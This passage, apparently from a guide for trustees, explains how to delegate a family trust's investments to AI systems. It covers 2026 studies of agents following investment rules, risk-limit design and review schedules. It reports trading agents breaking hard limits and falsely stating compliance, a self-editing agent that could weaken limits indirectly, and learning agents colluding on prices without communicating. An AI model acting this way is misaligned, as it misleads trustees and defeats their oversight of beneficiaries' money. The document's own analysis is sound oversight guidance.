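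9. **Silence.** If the terms do not clearly allow an action, the system does not take it. If an unlisted asset arrives without a purchase, the system holds it, buys no more and asks the trustees for instructions.
10. **No reply.** If the trustees do not answer, the existing terms continue. The system never treats silence as approval, and sends the question to a second named person after five business days.

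## Do AI systems keep to a written investment policy?

The specimen terms for the widow's trust require a separate program to check every order. Trustees could do without that program if an AI system could reliably follow a written investment policy. Experiments from 2026 suggest that language models follow written limits most of the time, which is not reliable enough for an absolute limit.

### One policy, 44 agents

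The system that Ang and colleagues built works within an investment policy statement, in six steps:

1. A macro agent classifies the economy as expanding, late in its cycle, in recession or recovering.
2. Agents for the 18 asset classes forecast returns and volatility, and write memos to justify their forecasts.
3. A covariance agent estimates how the asset classes move together.
4. Each of 21 construction agents proposes a portfolio by a different method.
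5. A risk-officer agent reports on every proposal, and the construction agents review each other's work and vote.
6. A chief-investment-officer agent combines the proposals into one portfolio and writes a memo for the investment committee.

One more agent revises the others, bringing the total to 44. The language models handle judgement and writing, while ordinary programs do the arithmetic.

Nineteen of the agents use standard construction methods, such as giving every asset class an equal weight or minimizing volatility. The twentieth searches the literature for a method that the others don't use. The last one builds a portfolio as different as possible from the average of the rest, while keeping a minimum ratio of return to risk. Each agent reviews two others, then ranks its five favorites and marks one proposal as the worst.

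The vote does not decide the final portfolio. In the example run, 18 agents marked the deliberately different portfolio as the worst, yet it still received a 2.7% weight in the final combination. The largest weight, 11.1%, went to a method that had finished 19th, because the chief-investment-officer agent favored proposals close to the average of all 21. According to the paper, this is intentional, because the vote is meant to find errors and bring out disagreement. A committee that wants to know why it was given a particular portfolio should therefore read the final memo rather than the vote.

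### The March 2026 run

The example policy has two hard limits and three soft targets.

| Policy item | Requirement | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted assets | 18 liquid asset classes | Hard limit | Met |
| Tracking error against a 60/40 benchmark | At most 6% | Hard limit | 2.41% |
| Expected return | Inflation plus 3% to 4% | Soft target | 6.87%, met |
| Expected volatility | 8% to 12% | Soft target | 7.54%, too low |
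| Drawdown | At most 25% | Soft target | 25.6% in a simulation, too large |

The recommended portfolio held 44.9% in shares. In a simulation of 1996 to 2026 that kept its weights fixed, its drawdown was smaller than the benchmark's 34.3%. The paper attributes the difference mostly to the portfolio's lower risk.

The risk-officer agent flagged the low volatility, and the chief-investment-officer agent accepted it as a deliberate choice late in the economic cycle. Such misses go into the memo, and the committee can approve or reject them. The paper suggests that the committee record its response to each miss, so that it cannot approve the memo unread.

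The portfolio took too little risk to meet the volatility target but too much to meet the drawdown target. Raising its risk enough to reach 8% volatility would have deepened the simulated drawdown to roughly 27%. If both targets had been hard limits, the agents would have had to find a different kind of portfolio or stop without one. Treating the targets as soft was sensible, but a trustee would want to know beforehand which one the system will relax when it cannot meet both.

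The portfolio's tracking error was less than half the 6% limit, so the run did not test the limit. The risk-officer agent enforces it, and the chief-investment-officer agent has instructions to comply. The paper describes no separate program that would reject a portfolio over 6%. Policy compliance has a 15% weight in the score for each construction method, although the paper calls compliance non-negotiable in the final portfolio. A strong simulated return can offset weak compliance in that score, so the final check has to catch any remaining violations.

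### Why one run proves little

A single run is not enough to measure how often a system breaches its policy. Ang and colleagues warn that a second run for the same date could produce different numbers, because language models can answer identical prompts differently even with settings meant to prevent this.

Past data cannot provide a fair test, because the models' training data already includes what markets did. Developers can remove names and dates from the test data and tell the model to use only the evidence supplied, but the paper does not claim that this removes the problem. Some models are trained only on data up to a chosen date, but they are much smaller than the leading models.

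This contamination affects tests of some limits more than others. Knowing about the crash of 2008 helps a model avoid a large drawdown in a back-test, so the result would overstate how well it meets a drawdown target. Past data can still test whether the model keeps to a 70% cap on shares, because knowing about the crash does not help it add up the weights in a portfolio.

Because the authors also have a business interest in such systems, repeated tests by people without one would be more useful than another run by the same team.

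### An agent that may rewrite the others

After each rebalancing period, the system's "meta agent" compares the other agents' forecasts with actual returns over the past three years. It looks for systematic mistakes, then edits the other agents' prompts and code. For example, if one forecasting method kept overestimating returns late in the economic cycle, the meta agent might give that method less weight.

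The system may edit only the files on a declared list, which leaves out the investment policy and the instructions for complying with it. A person must approve any change above a certain level of importance. The system makes less important changes by itself and logs the evidence and reasons for each. The paper gives no figure for that level, and says it will take time to find out whether the changes improve anything.

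Even if the policy document is protected, changes elsewhere in the system can weaken the policy. Tracking error depends on the covariance agent's estimates, so a change in how that agent makes them could lower the calculated tracking error from 6.5% to 5.5% without any change to the policy. The paper does not mention these estimates when it describes the protected files. Trustees who hire a firm with such a system should ask it to give the estimates the same protection as the policy.

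The system in *EvolveTrade* (2026) instead refines its own trading policy from experience. The version the paper presents as the best for January 2025 caps any one share at 15% of the portfolio and the three largest at 40% together. This version labels the caps non-negotiable, but they are part of the text that the system refines.

One of the rules in that text requires more cash whenever expected volatility would rise more than 10% above the previous day's level. On its own, this rule would let the widow's trust go from 10.4% volatility to 16%, the level of an all-share portfolio, within five trading days, because no single day's increase would exceed 10%. The fixed 11% limit in the specimen terms would stop the same rise on the first day.

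### Language models that trade under written rules

*LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring whether agents follow a client's instructions. It gave five language models pretend money to trade at live prices from April 13 to May 13, 2026. Every four hours, each agent could trade six cryptocurrencies and 17 American stocks.

The written rules had three ranks. The system's hard rules limited borrowing, capped any single order at 20% of the account, and suspended trading after a 5% loss in a day. The client's hard rules included a cap on the holding in any one asset. The client's soft preferences ranked lowest, such as keeping between 5% and 15% in cash and not reversing a trade within an hour. Before trading, each agent had to list the rules it had checked. A separate program then tested the agent's decisions against the rules, and another language model scored how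 well the agent's explanation addressed them.

| Model | Hard-rule pass rate | Score for explanation (0 to 1) | Return over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 0.88 | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88% | 0.62 | 5.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83% | 0.78 | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68% | 0.68 | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 61% | 0.51 | 4.4% |

Even the best model failed the hard rules about one time in nine, or roughly twice every three days if each decision counts equally.

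Many of the failures came from arithmetic errors. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Max in particular kept breaking the cap on a single asset, often because they made mistakes when combining the existing holding, the new order and the change in price. The widow's trustees would face the same problem if a system approved five $300,000 orders one at a time without adding them up.

Returns did not show how well a system complied with the policy. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 earned almost the same amount, but one broke the hard rules much more often, and a trustee who saw only the performance reports could not have told which. The systems' explanations were not a reliable guide to compliance either. DeepSeek-V3.2 passed nearly as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro, although its written checks were much poorer and some relied on wrong figures for its own portfolio.

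The experiment's design may have encouraged breaches. The prompt forbade agents to break the hard rules, but it also described profit as their "primary mission" and told them to seek it aggressively within their boundaries. The soft preferences penalized an agent for doing nothing twice in a row. A trustee's instructions would be very different and might produce fewer breaches. The experiment also lasted only a month, and developers have since released newer models.

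Newer models still make this kind of mistake. *ReguSim* (2026) tested several of them on the rules of a simulated stock market, not on a client's mandate. The average rejection rate for orders was 8.9% for GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% for Claude Fable and 18.9% for Kimi K3. Some of the rejected orders broke rules that the models lacked the information to check, so the rates partly reflect the test's design. GPT-6 Astra also traded less than the others, executing orders on 15.6% of its valid decisions, compared with 38.0% for Claude Fable.

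In one failure that is harder to excuse, a model wrote that a share had risen 15.4%, more than the 10% that the rules allowed in a day. It then tried to sell at that price and wrote that the order complied with every rule. The market's checks blocked such orders.

More complicated limits can make mistakes more likely. *Constructing a Portfolio Optimization Benchmark Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to choose the best portfolio under various constraints. Gemini's accuracy fell as the constraints became more complex, especially when there were many assets or the options were similar. GPT was steadier on most objectives, and Llama did worst overall. This is a reason to give a language model a short policy and leave long lists of numerical limits to a program.

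Trustees also depend on what a system reports about its own compliance. *FinSkillBench* (2026) tests this in 40 tasks. An agent must turn limits on weights, sectors and sometimes tracking error into settings for an optimizer, then state which limits the resulting portfolio meets. If that statement is wrong, the agent scores zero, however good the portfolio is. Trustees could reasonably score a manager's system the same way, because they won't look further if it falsely reports compliance.

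### Training a system to follow the rules

Developers can also build the rules into a system's training. Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Investment Mandates*, did this with a system that learns by trial and error on market data and does not read a policy. Each day, the system divided a portfolio among ten funds that held shares, bonds or commodities. The mandate had six rules, whose limits depended on the state of the market. For example, shares had to make up 40% to 80% of the portfolio in a rising market but no more than 30% in a crisis.

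The researchers trained several versions on data from 2005 to 2020 and tested them on data from 2021 to May 2026. They also tested a simple, untrained program that only applied the rules.

| Version | Days in breach | Total return |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to earn returns | 96% to 98% | 92% to 116% |
| Trained with a penalty for each breach | 33.4% | 59% |
| Trained with the rules as part of its objective | 4.8% | 40% |
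| Simple program that applied the rules | 0% | 58% |

The versions in the first row never learned the rules, so their result shows how far a return-seeking portfolio strays from this mandate, not how well they follow instructions. The penalty worked only partly, because a breach still produced a net gain whenever the extra return was larger than the penalty. Shares did well in the test period, so holding too many of them often produced such a gain. A trustee must keep to a hard limit regardless of the extra return a breach might bring.

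The third version broke the rules on about 65 trading days in a little over five years. It did worst in a crisis, when it broke them on about a quarter of days, partly because it was slow to sell shares when the crisis began. The crisis figure varied widely between training runs.

The simple program never broke a rule, and it earned more than the version with the rules in its objective. The returns come from one test period and ignore trading costs, so they are weak evidence of which approach would earn more in future. The compliance result is more dependable, because the program could choose only permitted portfolios.

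Even a record of no breaches depends on the accuracy of the market labels used to check it. Another model labeled each day as a rising market, a falling market or a crisis, and the label determined which limits applied. The simple program held 50% in shares until the label changed to "crisis". If the label had changed a week late, the program would have held too many shares for that week without recording a breach.

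### A prompt, a second model or separate code

| Where the limit is | What happens to a bad order | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | It goes ahead | Zhao and colleagues found hard-rule pass rates of 61% to 89% | The model may misread the rule or get the sum wrong |
| In the instructions of a second model | It stops if the second model notices | Ang and colleagues use this method but report no breach rate | Both models may make the same mistake |
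| In separate code | It stops, or the code changes it | In tests by Yıldız and colleagues, a program that applied the rules never broke them | The code can check only what someone has defined, with the data it receives |

Trustees can easily write a limit into a language model's prompt, and the limit can cover almost anything. For example, they can tell the model to ask them before acting on news of the widow's health, a rule that would be hard to write as a formula.

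A second model helps only if it catches the first one's mistakes. Suppose a system breaks a limit in 33 of 300 trades (11%), and a second model misses one breach in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, about three of the 33 bad trades will get through. If the second model misreads the portfolio in the same way as the first, all 33 could. Ang and colleagues consider shared errors the risk most likely to worry a chief investment officer, and recommend using models from different developers alongside ordinary programs.

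Zhao and colleagues used a program rather than a language model to detect breaches, then passed its findings to the model that scored the explanations. Trustees could divide the work similarly, using code to check the numbers and a second model to look for anything odd in the reasons given for a trade.

Separate code is the most dependable way to enforce numerical limits. *BiasMix-Finance* (2026) had language models recommend portfolios, then used code to replace any that broke a limit with the nearest permitted one. After this step, no final portfolio broke a limit, whichever model or style of prompt was tested.

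But repairing a proposal can leave a trust with a different portfolio than blocking it would. Suppose the widow's trust has 60% in shares and the system proposes 80%. Blocking the proposal keeps the trust at 60%, while repairing it moves the trust to about 64.9%, the most that the 11% volatility limit allows. The repair lowers the widow's expected income by about $9,800 a year and raises expected growth for her children by about $24,500.

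Nobody proposed that mix, yet it complies with the specimen terms. The change is just under the five points that would require the trustees' approval, and the widow's expected income stays just above the $270,000 target. With automatic repair, a system that always proposed too many shares would keep the trust at the highest risk its limits allow. Trustees should therefore have the program block proposals that breach the limits and report how many it blocks. Automatic repair makes more sense when market movements cause a breach and the trustees have already decided how far to trade back.

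Even a well-trained system still needs the blocking program. Yıldız and colleagues call such a safeguard "non-negotiable" in practice, even for their own trained system. Training still helps, because a system that usually stays within the limits submits fewer orders that the program must block.

### No test of a trustee's mandate

None of these experiments gave an AI system a mandate like a trustee's. The client in the *LiveMACE* experiment allowed borrowing and wanted the agent to trade actively. The policy in *The Self-Driving Portfolio* would suit a pension fund better, but it sets one objective for the whole portfolio and doesn't have to balance the competing interests of a widow and children. The results therefore give no estimate of how often a system would cut the widow's income without permission, treat the trustees' silence as approval, or settle a conflict it should have referred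 to them.

Trustees can test part of this by letting a system propose trades for several months without placing them, and counting how many the checking program would have blocked. They would need a lot of trades, because a system that breaks a limit once in every 100 orders still has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 without a breach.

They would also need to test the system on difficult cases, because a portfolio seldom comes near its limits on an ordinary day. They could feed the system an out-of-date price, add an asset that the terms do not mention, or send a message in the name of the widow's son requesting more shares. The system should refuse to buy at the old price, hold the unmentioned asset and ask for instructions, and pass the son's message to the trustees.

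## Can a portfolio obey every limit and still harm the beneficiaries?

A program that checks every order can keep the widow's portfolio within its limits, but that doesn't help if the trustees chose the wrong limits. Most limits are proxies for something harder to measure. For instance, trustees usually cap tracking error to avoid nasty surprises, but a portfolio can stay under the cap and still produce them.

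### Beating the benchmark by taking more risk

In 1992 the American finance professor Richard Roll worked out which portfolio a manager would choose if the client wanted only to beat a benchmark and limited only tracking error. Roll found that such portfolios have several undesirable properties, including a tendency to be riskier than the benchmark (recounted in Bertrand 2010, *Another Look at Portfolio Optimization under Tracking-Error Constraints*). A manager can beat the benchmark on average by holding more of the assets with the highest expected returns, which are often the ones that made the benchmark risky.

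Suppose the 2% tracking-error limit were the only limit on the widow's trust. A system instructed to beat the 60/40 benchmark would move money from bonds to shares until it held 72.6% in shares, where tracking error reaches 2%. Volatility would rise from 10.35% to 12.05%, and expected return from 5.8% to about 6.2%. The system would look skillful, although the higher return would come only from taking more risk. The widow's expected income would fall by about $25,000 a year, and expected growth for her children would rise by about $63,000.

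Tracking error doesn't depend on the direction of a bet. Cutting shares to 47.4% produces the same 2% tracking error as raising them to 72.6%, but it lowers volatility to 8.8%. A portfolio's variance (its volatility squared) is the benchmark's variance, plus the square of the tracking error, plus twice the covariance between the benchmark and the bet (a measure of how far the two move together). At 72.6% shares, that is 107 + 4 + 34 = 145. The tracking error itself adds only 4. The other 34 arises because the extra shares lose money in the same years as the benchmark. At 47.4% shares, the covariance is negative, so the sum is 107 + 4 − 34 = 77.

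Roll's remedy was to add a constraint on beta, measured here against the benchmark. The 72.6% portfolio has a beta of about 1.16. If the trustees required a beta of 1, a system with only these two funds would have to stay at 60% shares. A system with more funds could still try to beat the benchmark, as long as its bets did not simply magnify the benchmark's movements.

### What a ceiling on total risk costs

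*Portfolio Optimization with Tracking-Error Constraints* (Jorion, 2003) examined a ceiling on total volatility instead. Portfolios with the same tracking error form a rather flat ellipse on a chart of return against risk, so a manager near the top of it can reduce risk a lot by giving up a little expected return. Jorion concluded that investors such as pension plans should generally focus on total risk, because a manager with only a tracking-error limit ignores total risk.

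The widow's trust is too simple to show the full benefit, since only two mixes of its funds have a tracking error of exactly 2%. An 11% volatility ceiling only limits shares to about 64.9%. Suppose the trustees add a third fund with an expected return of 6.5%, a volatility of 14%, and correlations of 0.5 with shares and 0.2 with bonds. The table shows the portfolio with the highest expected return in each case.

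| Funds available | Limits | Shares / bonds / third fund | Expected return | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Tracking error 2% | 73 / 27 / – | 6.18% | 12.05% |
| Two | Tracking error 2%, volatility 11% | 65 / 35 / – | 5.95% | 11.0% |
| Three | Tracking error 2% | 68 / 25 / 7 | 6.22% | 11.8% |
| Three | Tracking error 2%, volatility 11% | 58 / 27 / 15 | 6.13% | 11.0% |

The ceiling reduces expected return by about $23,000 a year with two funds, but by about $10,000 with three, because the system can then replace some shares with an asset that moves less closely with them.

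The ceiling can conflict with the tracking-error limit when markets become more volatile. Lucchetti, Nicolau and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling Tracking Error Volatility and Value-at-Risk in Active Portfolio Management*, studied this trade-off by finding the lowest value at risk (the loss a portfolio should rarely exceed) at each level of tracking error. If the trustees raised their estimate of share volatility to 21%, the two-fund trust would have to cut shares to about 47% to return to the 11% ceiling. Its tracking error would then be 2.6%, above the limit, so no mix of the two funds could meet both limits.

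*How risk managers should fix tracking error volatility and value-at-risk constraints* recommends a minimum tracking error as well as a maximum, together with a cap on value at risk. The minimum is useful when the benchmark itself is too risky, because a safer portfolio then has to depart from it. If the tracking-error limit conflicts with the value-at-risk cap, the specimen terms require the system to refer the conflict to the trustees. They would have good reason to relax the tracking-error limit first, because a portfolio that does no worse than its index can still leave the widow without enough to live on.

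### Why investors limit managers

Limits exist partly because managers and investors can want different things. A mutual fund attracts money by finishing the year ahead of its rivals, so a manager who is behind in September may be tempted to take more risk. In 1997 the economists Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison found signs of this in the shares that funds held. Other researchers measured risk from funds' returns, corrected for biases in that method, and did not find it. A developer who trains an AI system to beat an index gives it much the same incentive, even though it earns no bonus.

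Fear of dismissal can instead push managers towards copying the index. In November 2026 Dagens PS's *Fick sparken för att de undvek AI-hajpen*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that British fund managers had complained to the financial regulator, the FCA, that pension clients had dismissed them for holding too little American technology stock. Technology shares then fell sharply. Portfolio.hu's *Megszólalt a brit felügyelet* (2026) reported that the FCA plans to remind trustees to consider a manager's stated aims and style and how it limits concentration.

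The fall does not prove that the managers were right, because a manager who had avoided technology shares for years could still be behind the index. But trustees who dismiss managers for trailing an index encourage the next manager to hold whatever the index holds. A tight tracking-error limit would have the same effect on an automated system.

### Different labels for the same exposure

An index can become concentrated without the trust making any trades. Portfolio.hu's *Kimondta a felügyelet* (2026) reports that eight companies, including Apple, Nvidia and Microsoft, make up about 25% of the MSCI World share index. If the widow's trust holds its 60% share allocation in a fund that follows this index, 15% of her trust is invested in those eight companies. They average less than 2% of the trust each, so they can all pass the 5% cap on a single company, and the effective number of holdings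 is still well above 30. If the same index is the benchmark for shares, this concentration adds nothing to tracking error.

Other holdings may also depend on the AI industry, even if they are classified differently. In October 2026 The Pensions Regulator published guidance on hidden exposure to the industry. Arab48's *بريطانيا تطالب بفحص محافظ التقاعد الاستثمارية* (2026) lists infrastructure, energy, property and finance among the sectors where this exposure may be found. Suppose the widow's trust also has $400,000 in power companies and data-center landlords, and $600,000 in bonds from companies that build or finance data centers. A program would classify these as utilities, property and bonds. With the $1.5 million in the eight large companies, a quarter of the trust would depend on continued spending on AI.

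Actuarial Post's *TPR guidance on “hidden” AI risks in pension portfolios* reports that the regulator expects trustees to look at the whole portfolio, test it against severe but plausible market conditions, and ask whether it would stay diversified if correlations changed. A&O Shearman's *UK Pensions* (2026) adds that trustees should review how passive funds grow more concentrated as AI companies rise in value, and ask active managers whether borrowing or a shortage of buyers could worsen losses. The regulator wants a proportionate response and does not tell trustees to sell.

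A stress test on the widow's trust might assume that the AI-linked shares halve, the linked bonds lose 20%, and all other shares fall by 15%. The loss would be about $1.7 million, or 17% of the trust. The percentages are invented, and the trustees could dispute each one, but the test shows the combined loss across holdings that are listed under separate asset classes.

In November 2026 the Dutch central bank published a milder scenario, in which expected profit growth at technology companies was 20% lower and investors demanded more compensation for risk. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Pensioengeld zit voor €120 miljard in Amerikaanse techbedrijven* (2026) reports that American shares would fall by about 24% and Dutch pension funds' assets by almost 4.5%. The calculation covers only technology shares, so losses would be greater if the fall spread beyond them. If all the widow's shares fell by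 24%, her trust would lose $1.44 million, or 14.4%, because shares make up more than half of it.

A hard limit on "AI exposure" would be difficult to write. Most large companies use AI, and a bank that lends to one data center may depend very little on AI. The trustees would have to keep a list of companies and decide how much of each one's business to count. It would be more practical to run the stress test every quarter and require the system to refer the portfolio to them if the loss exceeds an agreed amount.

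Smaller trusts may find even that hard. A survey described by Portfolio.hu found that only about a quarter of British pension schemes with fewer than 100 members have a formal framework for managing risk, compared with about 90% of large ones. A retired teacher could at least ask the manager how much the trust would lose in the scenario.

### Losses that calm data conceals

If a system estimates risk from a few calm years, it may put the volatility of shares at 11%. A portfolio entirely of shares would then meet the 11% volatility limit. The specimen terms prevent this by fixing the estimate at 16%, but they also fix the correlation between shares and bonds at 0.2. If the correlation rose to 0.8 in a crisis, the benchmark's volatility would be 11.6% even if neither asset became more volatile.

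Volatility is also a poor guide to how bad a rare loss can be. De Dagelijkse Standaard cites falls in American shares of 49% after the internet bubble and 56% in the financial crisis. With bonds flat, a 56% fall would reduce the widow's trust from $10 million to $6.64 million. The trustees might not expect a portfolio with a stated volatility of about 10% to lose a third of its value.

A hard limit on drawdown can make a temporary loss permanent. Suppose the trustees set the limit at 20%, and share prices then fall by 35% while bonds stay flat. The trust is now worth $7.9 million, a drawdown of 21%, so the system sells all $3.9 million of shares and buys bonds. If share prices later return to their old level, the trust still has only $7.9 million, whereas it would have had $10 million again if it had kept the shares. At the example's 4% yield, the bonds pay the widow $316,000 a year, more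 than she received before the crash, but her children have lost the $2.1 million recovery.

Selling might also have been right. If shares had fallen by another 35%, the sale would have saved almost $1.4 million. A drawdown limit cannot distinguish between these cases, and it forces a choice between the widow and her children while the market is falling. The trustees should therefore use it to trigger a referral to them, and agree in advance how they will meet at short notice.

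### When many systems sell together

The five-day liquidity limit allows the widow's trust to hold $500,000 of a small-company fund that trades $500,000 a day, because the trust would sell $100,000 a day. But if ten trusts using similar systems each hold that much and sell at the same time, they will try to sell $1 million a day, twice the fund's usual volume. None of them will be able to sell its holding within five days, even though each passed its own liquidity test.

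Something similar happened in August 2007, before the current AI systems existed. One or more large funds that picked shares by computer had to cut their positions, and their selling caused losses at other funds with similar portfolios. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) reports that the funds had no formal connection. In the paper's simulation, which uses synthetic data, crowding raised the risk of a joint drawdown from 39.2% to 79.3%.

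Learning systems may also act together in ways nobody intended. Aldridge and Krawciw describe research by Dou and colleagues in which trading agents that learned by trial and error kept profits above the competitive level without communicating or agreeing to do so. Because the research used models of markets, it shows that such behavior is possible but not how common it is.

Trustees cannot see what other systems hold, but they can allow for it by setting stricter limits. If they assume that the trust's sales can make up only 5% of daily trading in a crisis, instead of 20%, the largest permitted holding in that fund falls to $125,000. The stricter limit narrows the trust's choice of investments, and in most years it will bring no benefit.

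### An allocation that pays the manager

In June 2022 the SEC, the American securities regulator, charged three subsidiaries of the brokerage Charles Schwab over an automated investment service. The subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million without admitting or denying the findings. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Brings Robo-Adviser Case Against Charles Schwab for Misleading Clients* (2022) explains that Schwab charged no advisory fee for the service but required clients to hold preset amounts of cash. Between March 2015 and November 2018 the portfolios held 6% to 29.4% of their assets in cash, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022).

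Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid. It told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" set the amount. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions holding the cash would earn clients less for the same risk. Schwab had chosen an allocation that earned the company money, and the software applied it as intended.

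The limits in the specimen terms would not reliably catch this. Suppose a manager with its own bank proposes 52% shares, 28% bonds and 20% cash for the widow's trust, and the trustees approve this mix. The bank pays the trust 3% on the cash and lends it at 5%.

- Shares are within the 50% to 70% range.
- Volatility is 8.8% and tracking error is 1.6%, so both limits are met.
- Expected income is $276,000, above the $270,000 target.

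The bank makes $40,000 a year from the trust's cash. Compared with the benchmark, the widow's expected income falls by $4,000 and her children's expected growth by $40,000. They get lower volatility in return, but a mix of about 48% shares and 52% bonds would be just as steady and should earn about $7,000 more a year. The 5% cap on any one company would block the arrangement only if the program counted a bank deposit as a claim on the bank. Trustees could fix the limits by adding a cap on cash, a requirement that cash earn a market rate, and a yearly statement of everything the manager and its affiliates earn from the trust.

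The SEC's case was about disclosure, so it does not stop a manager from holding a lot of cash if clients know why. NAPA, an association of American retirement-plan advisers, quotes Schwab's view that cash is "a key component of any sound investment strategy" and reports that the settlement money was to go into a fund for affected investors. The SEC also censured the subsidiaries and ordered them not to violate the antifraud rules, and they agreed to have an independent consultant review their disclosures and marketing.

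The notice attached to Charles Schwab's *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC Related to 2015-2018 Disclosures* now tells clients that Schwab earns income from the cash. It says the cash lowers performance under "certain market conditions", which is milder than the SEC's "most". A trustee with that notice would know about the conflict but would still have to work out how much the conflict cost the trust.

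### More limits, or better questions

Trustees could respond to these problems by adding limits, but each limit has a drawback. Daly and van Vuuren note in *Portfolio performance under tracking error and asset weight constraints* that restrictions on weights narrow the range of returns a manager can achieve. Adding a limit can never raise the highest forecast return available to a system.

The volatility ceiling costs the two-fund trust $23,000 a year if shares return 7%, but that forecast may be wrong. Ang and colleagues reported that standard methods gave forecasts for large American shares as low as 4%. If shares returned 4%, they would earn no more than bonds, and the ceiling would cost nothing. Trustees who doubt their forecasts should worry less about the cost of a limit on risk.

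More limits also mean more breaches. If market movements breach a single limit in 2% of months, the trustees have about a 22% chance of at least one breach in a year. With five unrelated limits of this kind, the chance is about 70%. Related limits would often be breached together, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, a sole trustee who keeps receiving harmless alerts may stop reading them.

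For the widow's trust, it would be sensible to keep only a few hard limits, each of which prevents something the others allow. The volatility ceiling stops the system from taking more risk to outperform, and the cap on shares still limits risk if someone lowers the volatility estimate. Tracking error could become a soft target, since exceeding it sometimes makes the trust safer. Stress tests work better as referral triggers than as hard limits because their results depend heavily on the scenario.

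The trustees should also briefly write down the trust's purpose, which is to pay the widow about $280,000 a year, rising with prices, and to leave her children capital with at least its present buying power. A program cannot test an order against that purpose as it would against a 70% cap, but it can calculate how each proposed change to the asset mix would affect the widow's expected income, the expected growth of her children's capital, the loss in the stress test and the manager's earnings. Those four figures should come from ordinary code, not from the AI system's explanation.

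Even this purpose may be impossible to meet in full. At 60/40 the capital is expected to grow by 3% a year. If prices rose by 4% a year, both the capital and the widow's income would lose buying power. The system should then report that the purpose cannot be met in full at the permitted level of risk. If it bought more shares to make up the difference, it would be deciding how much risk the family should bear.

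## How should trustees supervise a system that changes after they appoint it?

Six months after testing a system against sensible limits, trustees may be relying on a different system. The developer may have retrained it on newer data, or a supplier may have replaced the language model inside it. Neither section 9 of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act nor section 22 of the *Trustee Act 2000* sets an interval for reviewing a delegate, so trustees have to decide for themselves how often to review the system and what to check.

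### Sixty-three trading days between meetings

Trustees who meet once a quarter leave about 63 trading days between meetings, long enough for a system selling $100,000 of shares a day to sell all $6 million of shares in the widow's trust. The trustees could discover the sales only at their next review. The 50% minimum in the specimen terms would stop the system after ten days, provided the checking program worked. With a system this fast, much of the trustees' duty to review is to set up checks that run between meetings.

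Trustees also learn little from quarterly returns about whether the system has a fault. Suppose a fault costs the trust 1% a year, or $100,000, and the trust's tracking error is 1.8%. Chance alone will typically put a quarter's return about 0.9 percentage points above or below the benchmark's, while the fault lowers it by only 0.25 points. Trustees would need about 13 years of results to distinguish the fault from bad luck with reasonable confidence. They can learn more from a list of blocked orders and changes to the system.

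| When | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Before every order | A separate program tests the order, together with all waiting orders, against the hard limits | The program blocks bad orders |
| After each day's close | The program tests the whole portfolio, compares holdings with the custodian's records, and logs the version of every model in use | The program reports any difference |
| The same day | The trustees hear of any breach that an order caused, missing data, limits that conflict, or a version that nobody announced | A named trustee decides whether to stop the system |
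| Within five business days | The trustees hear of market-caused breaches and missed soft targets, with the reasons | A named trustee decides whether to raise it before the next meeting |
| Every quarter | The trustees review results after fees, blocked orders, waivers, changes to the system, and the total move in the target mix | All the trustees |
| Every year | The trustees review the investment policy, including the objectives, limits and estimates, against the family's circumstances | All the trustees |
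| Every year | The trustees review the delegation itself, including its cost, the contract, the insurance and a test of the stop | All the trustees |

The two yearly reviews cover different problems. A system may follow a policy perfectly after the policy has stopped suiting the widow, or it may no longer be worth keeping even though the policy is fine. If the system costs $20,000 a year, the trustees should compare its results with those of two index funds and a simple rebalancing rule. Trustees who hired a manager will also need evidence of these reviews if they rely on the statutory protection from liability.

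The trustees can also limit how much a system may do before the next meeting. For AI agents that deal with customers, Aldridge and Krawciw propose capping both the size of each action and the total over a set period, because many small actions can add up to a large one. The widow's trustees could let the system sell at most $1 million of investments between meetings without approval. That limit would have covered the rebalancing needed after the 40% fall in share prices in the earlier example.

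### Kinds of change

| Change | Why old tests may no longer apply | Who should approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on newer data | The model may have learned new patterns, some of them accidental | Nobody, if it follows an agreed schedule and passes the agreed tests; otherwise an independent reviewer |
| A vendor's model update | The new model may answer the same prompt differently | An independent reviewer, before the system uses it |
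| A new prompt | A few words can change which instruction the model puts first | An independent reviewer |
| A new data source | The data may use different units or dates, or have gaps | An independent reviewer |
| Self-revision, as by the agent that edits the others in *The Self-Driving Portfolio* | The system may differ from the tested version after every revision | An independent reviewer, each time |
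| A change to a limit, an estimate, a permission or the checking program | The check itself has changed | The trustees |

An independent reviewer here is a person or department outside the team that runs the system, such as the risk department at a large manager. Trustees who license a system and have no staff would need to pay a specialist or keep the tested version for as long as the vendor allows.

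After any of these changes, a clean record is weak evidence about the new version. If the system makes 300 trades a year and the vendor updates its model every quarter, each version handles only about 75 trades. A version that breaches a limit on an average of 1 in 100 trades has a 47% chance of completing 75 without a breach. Live trading is too slow to reveal such faults reliably, so the reviewer should run several hundred stored test orders through the new version before it trades.

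A system's performance can depend heavily on a single component. Aldridge and Krawciw describe research by Didisheim and colleagues on a share-trading strategy that uses a language model to turn news articles into numbers. The strategy's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return for the risk taken, was 1.5 with a small model from 2018 and 4.1 with a much larger one. A manager who tested the strategy with only one of these models would have had a poor idea of how it performed with the other.

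The type of change is only a rough guide to its importance, since a one-word edit to a prompt can matter more than a complete retraining. The reviewer could also run the old and new versions on the same 20 test portfolios. If the recommended share weight differs by more than one percentage point in any portfolio, the trustees should see the comparison before the new version trades. They can judge what the difference means for the widow and her children even if they cannot assess the prompt itself.

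### AXA Rosenberg's hidden error

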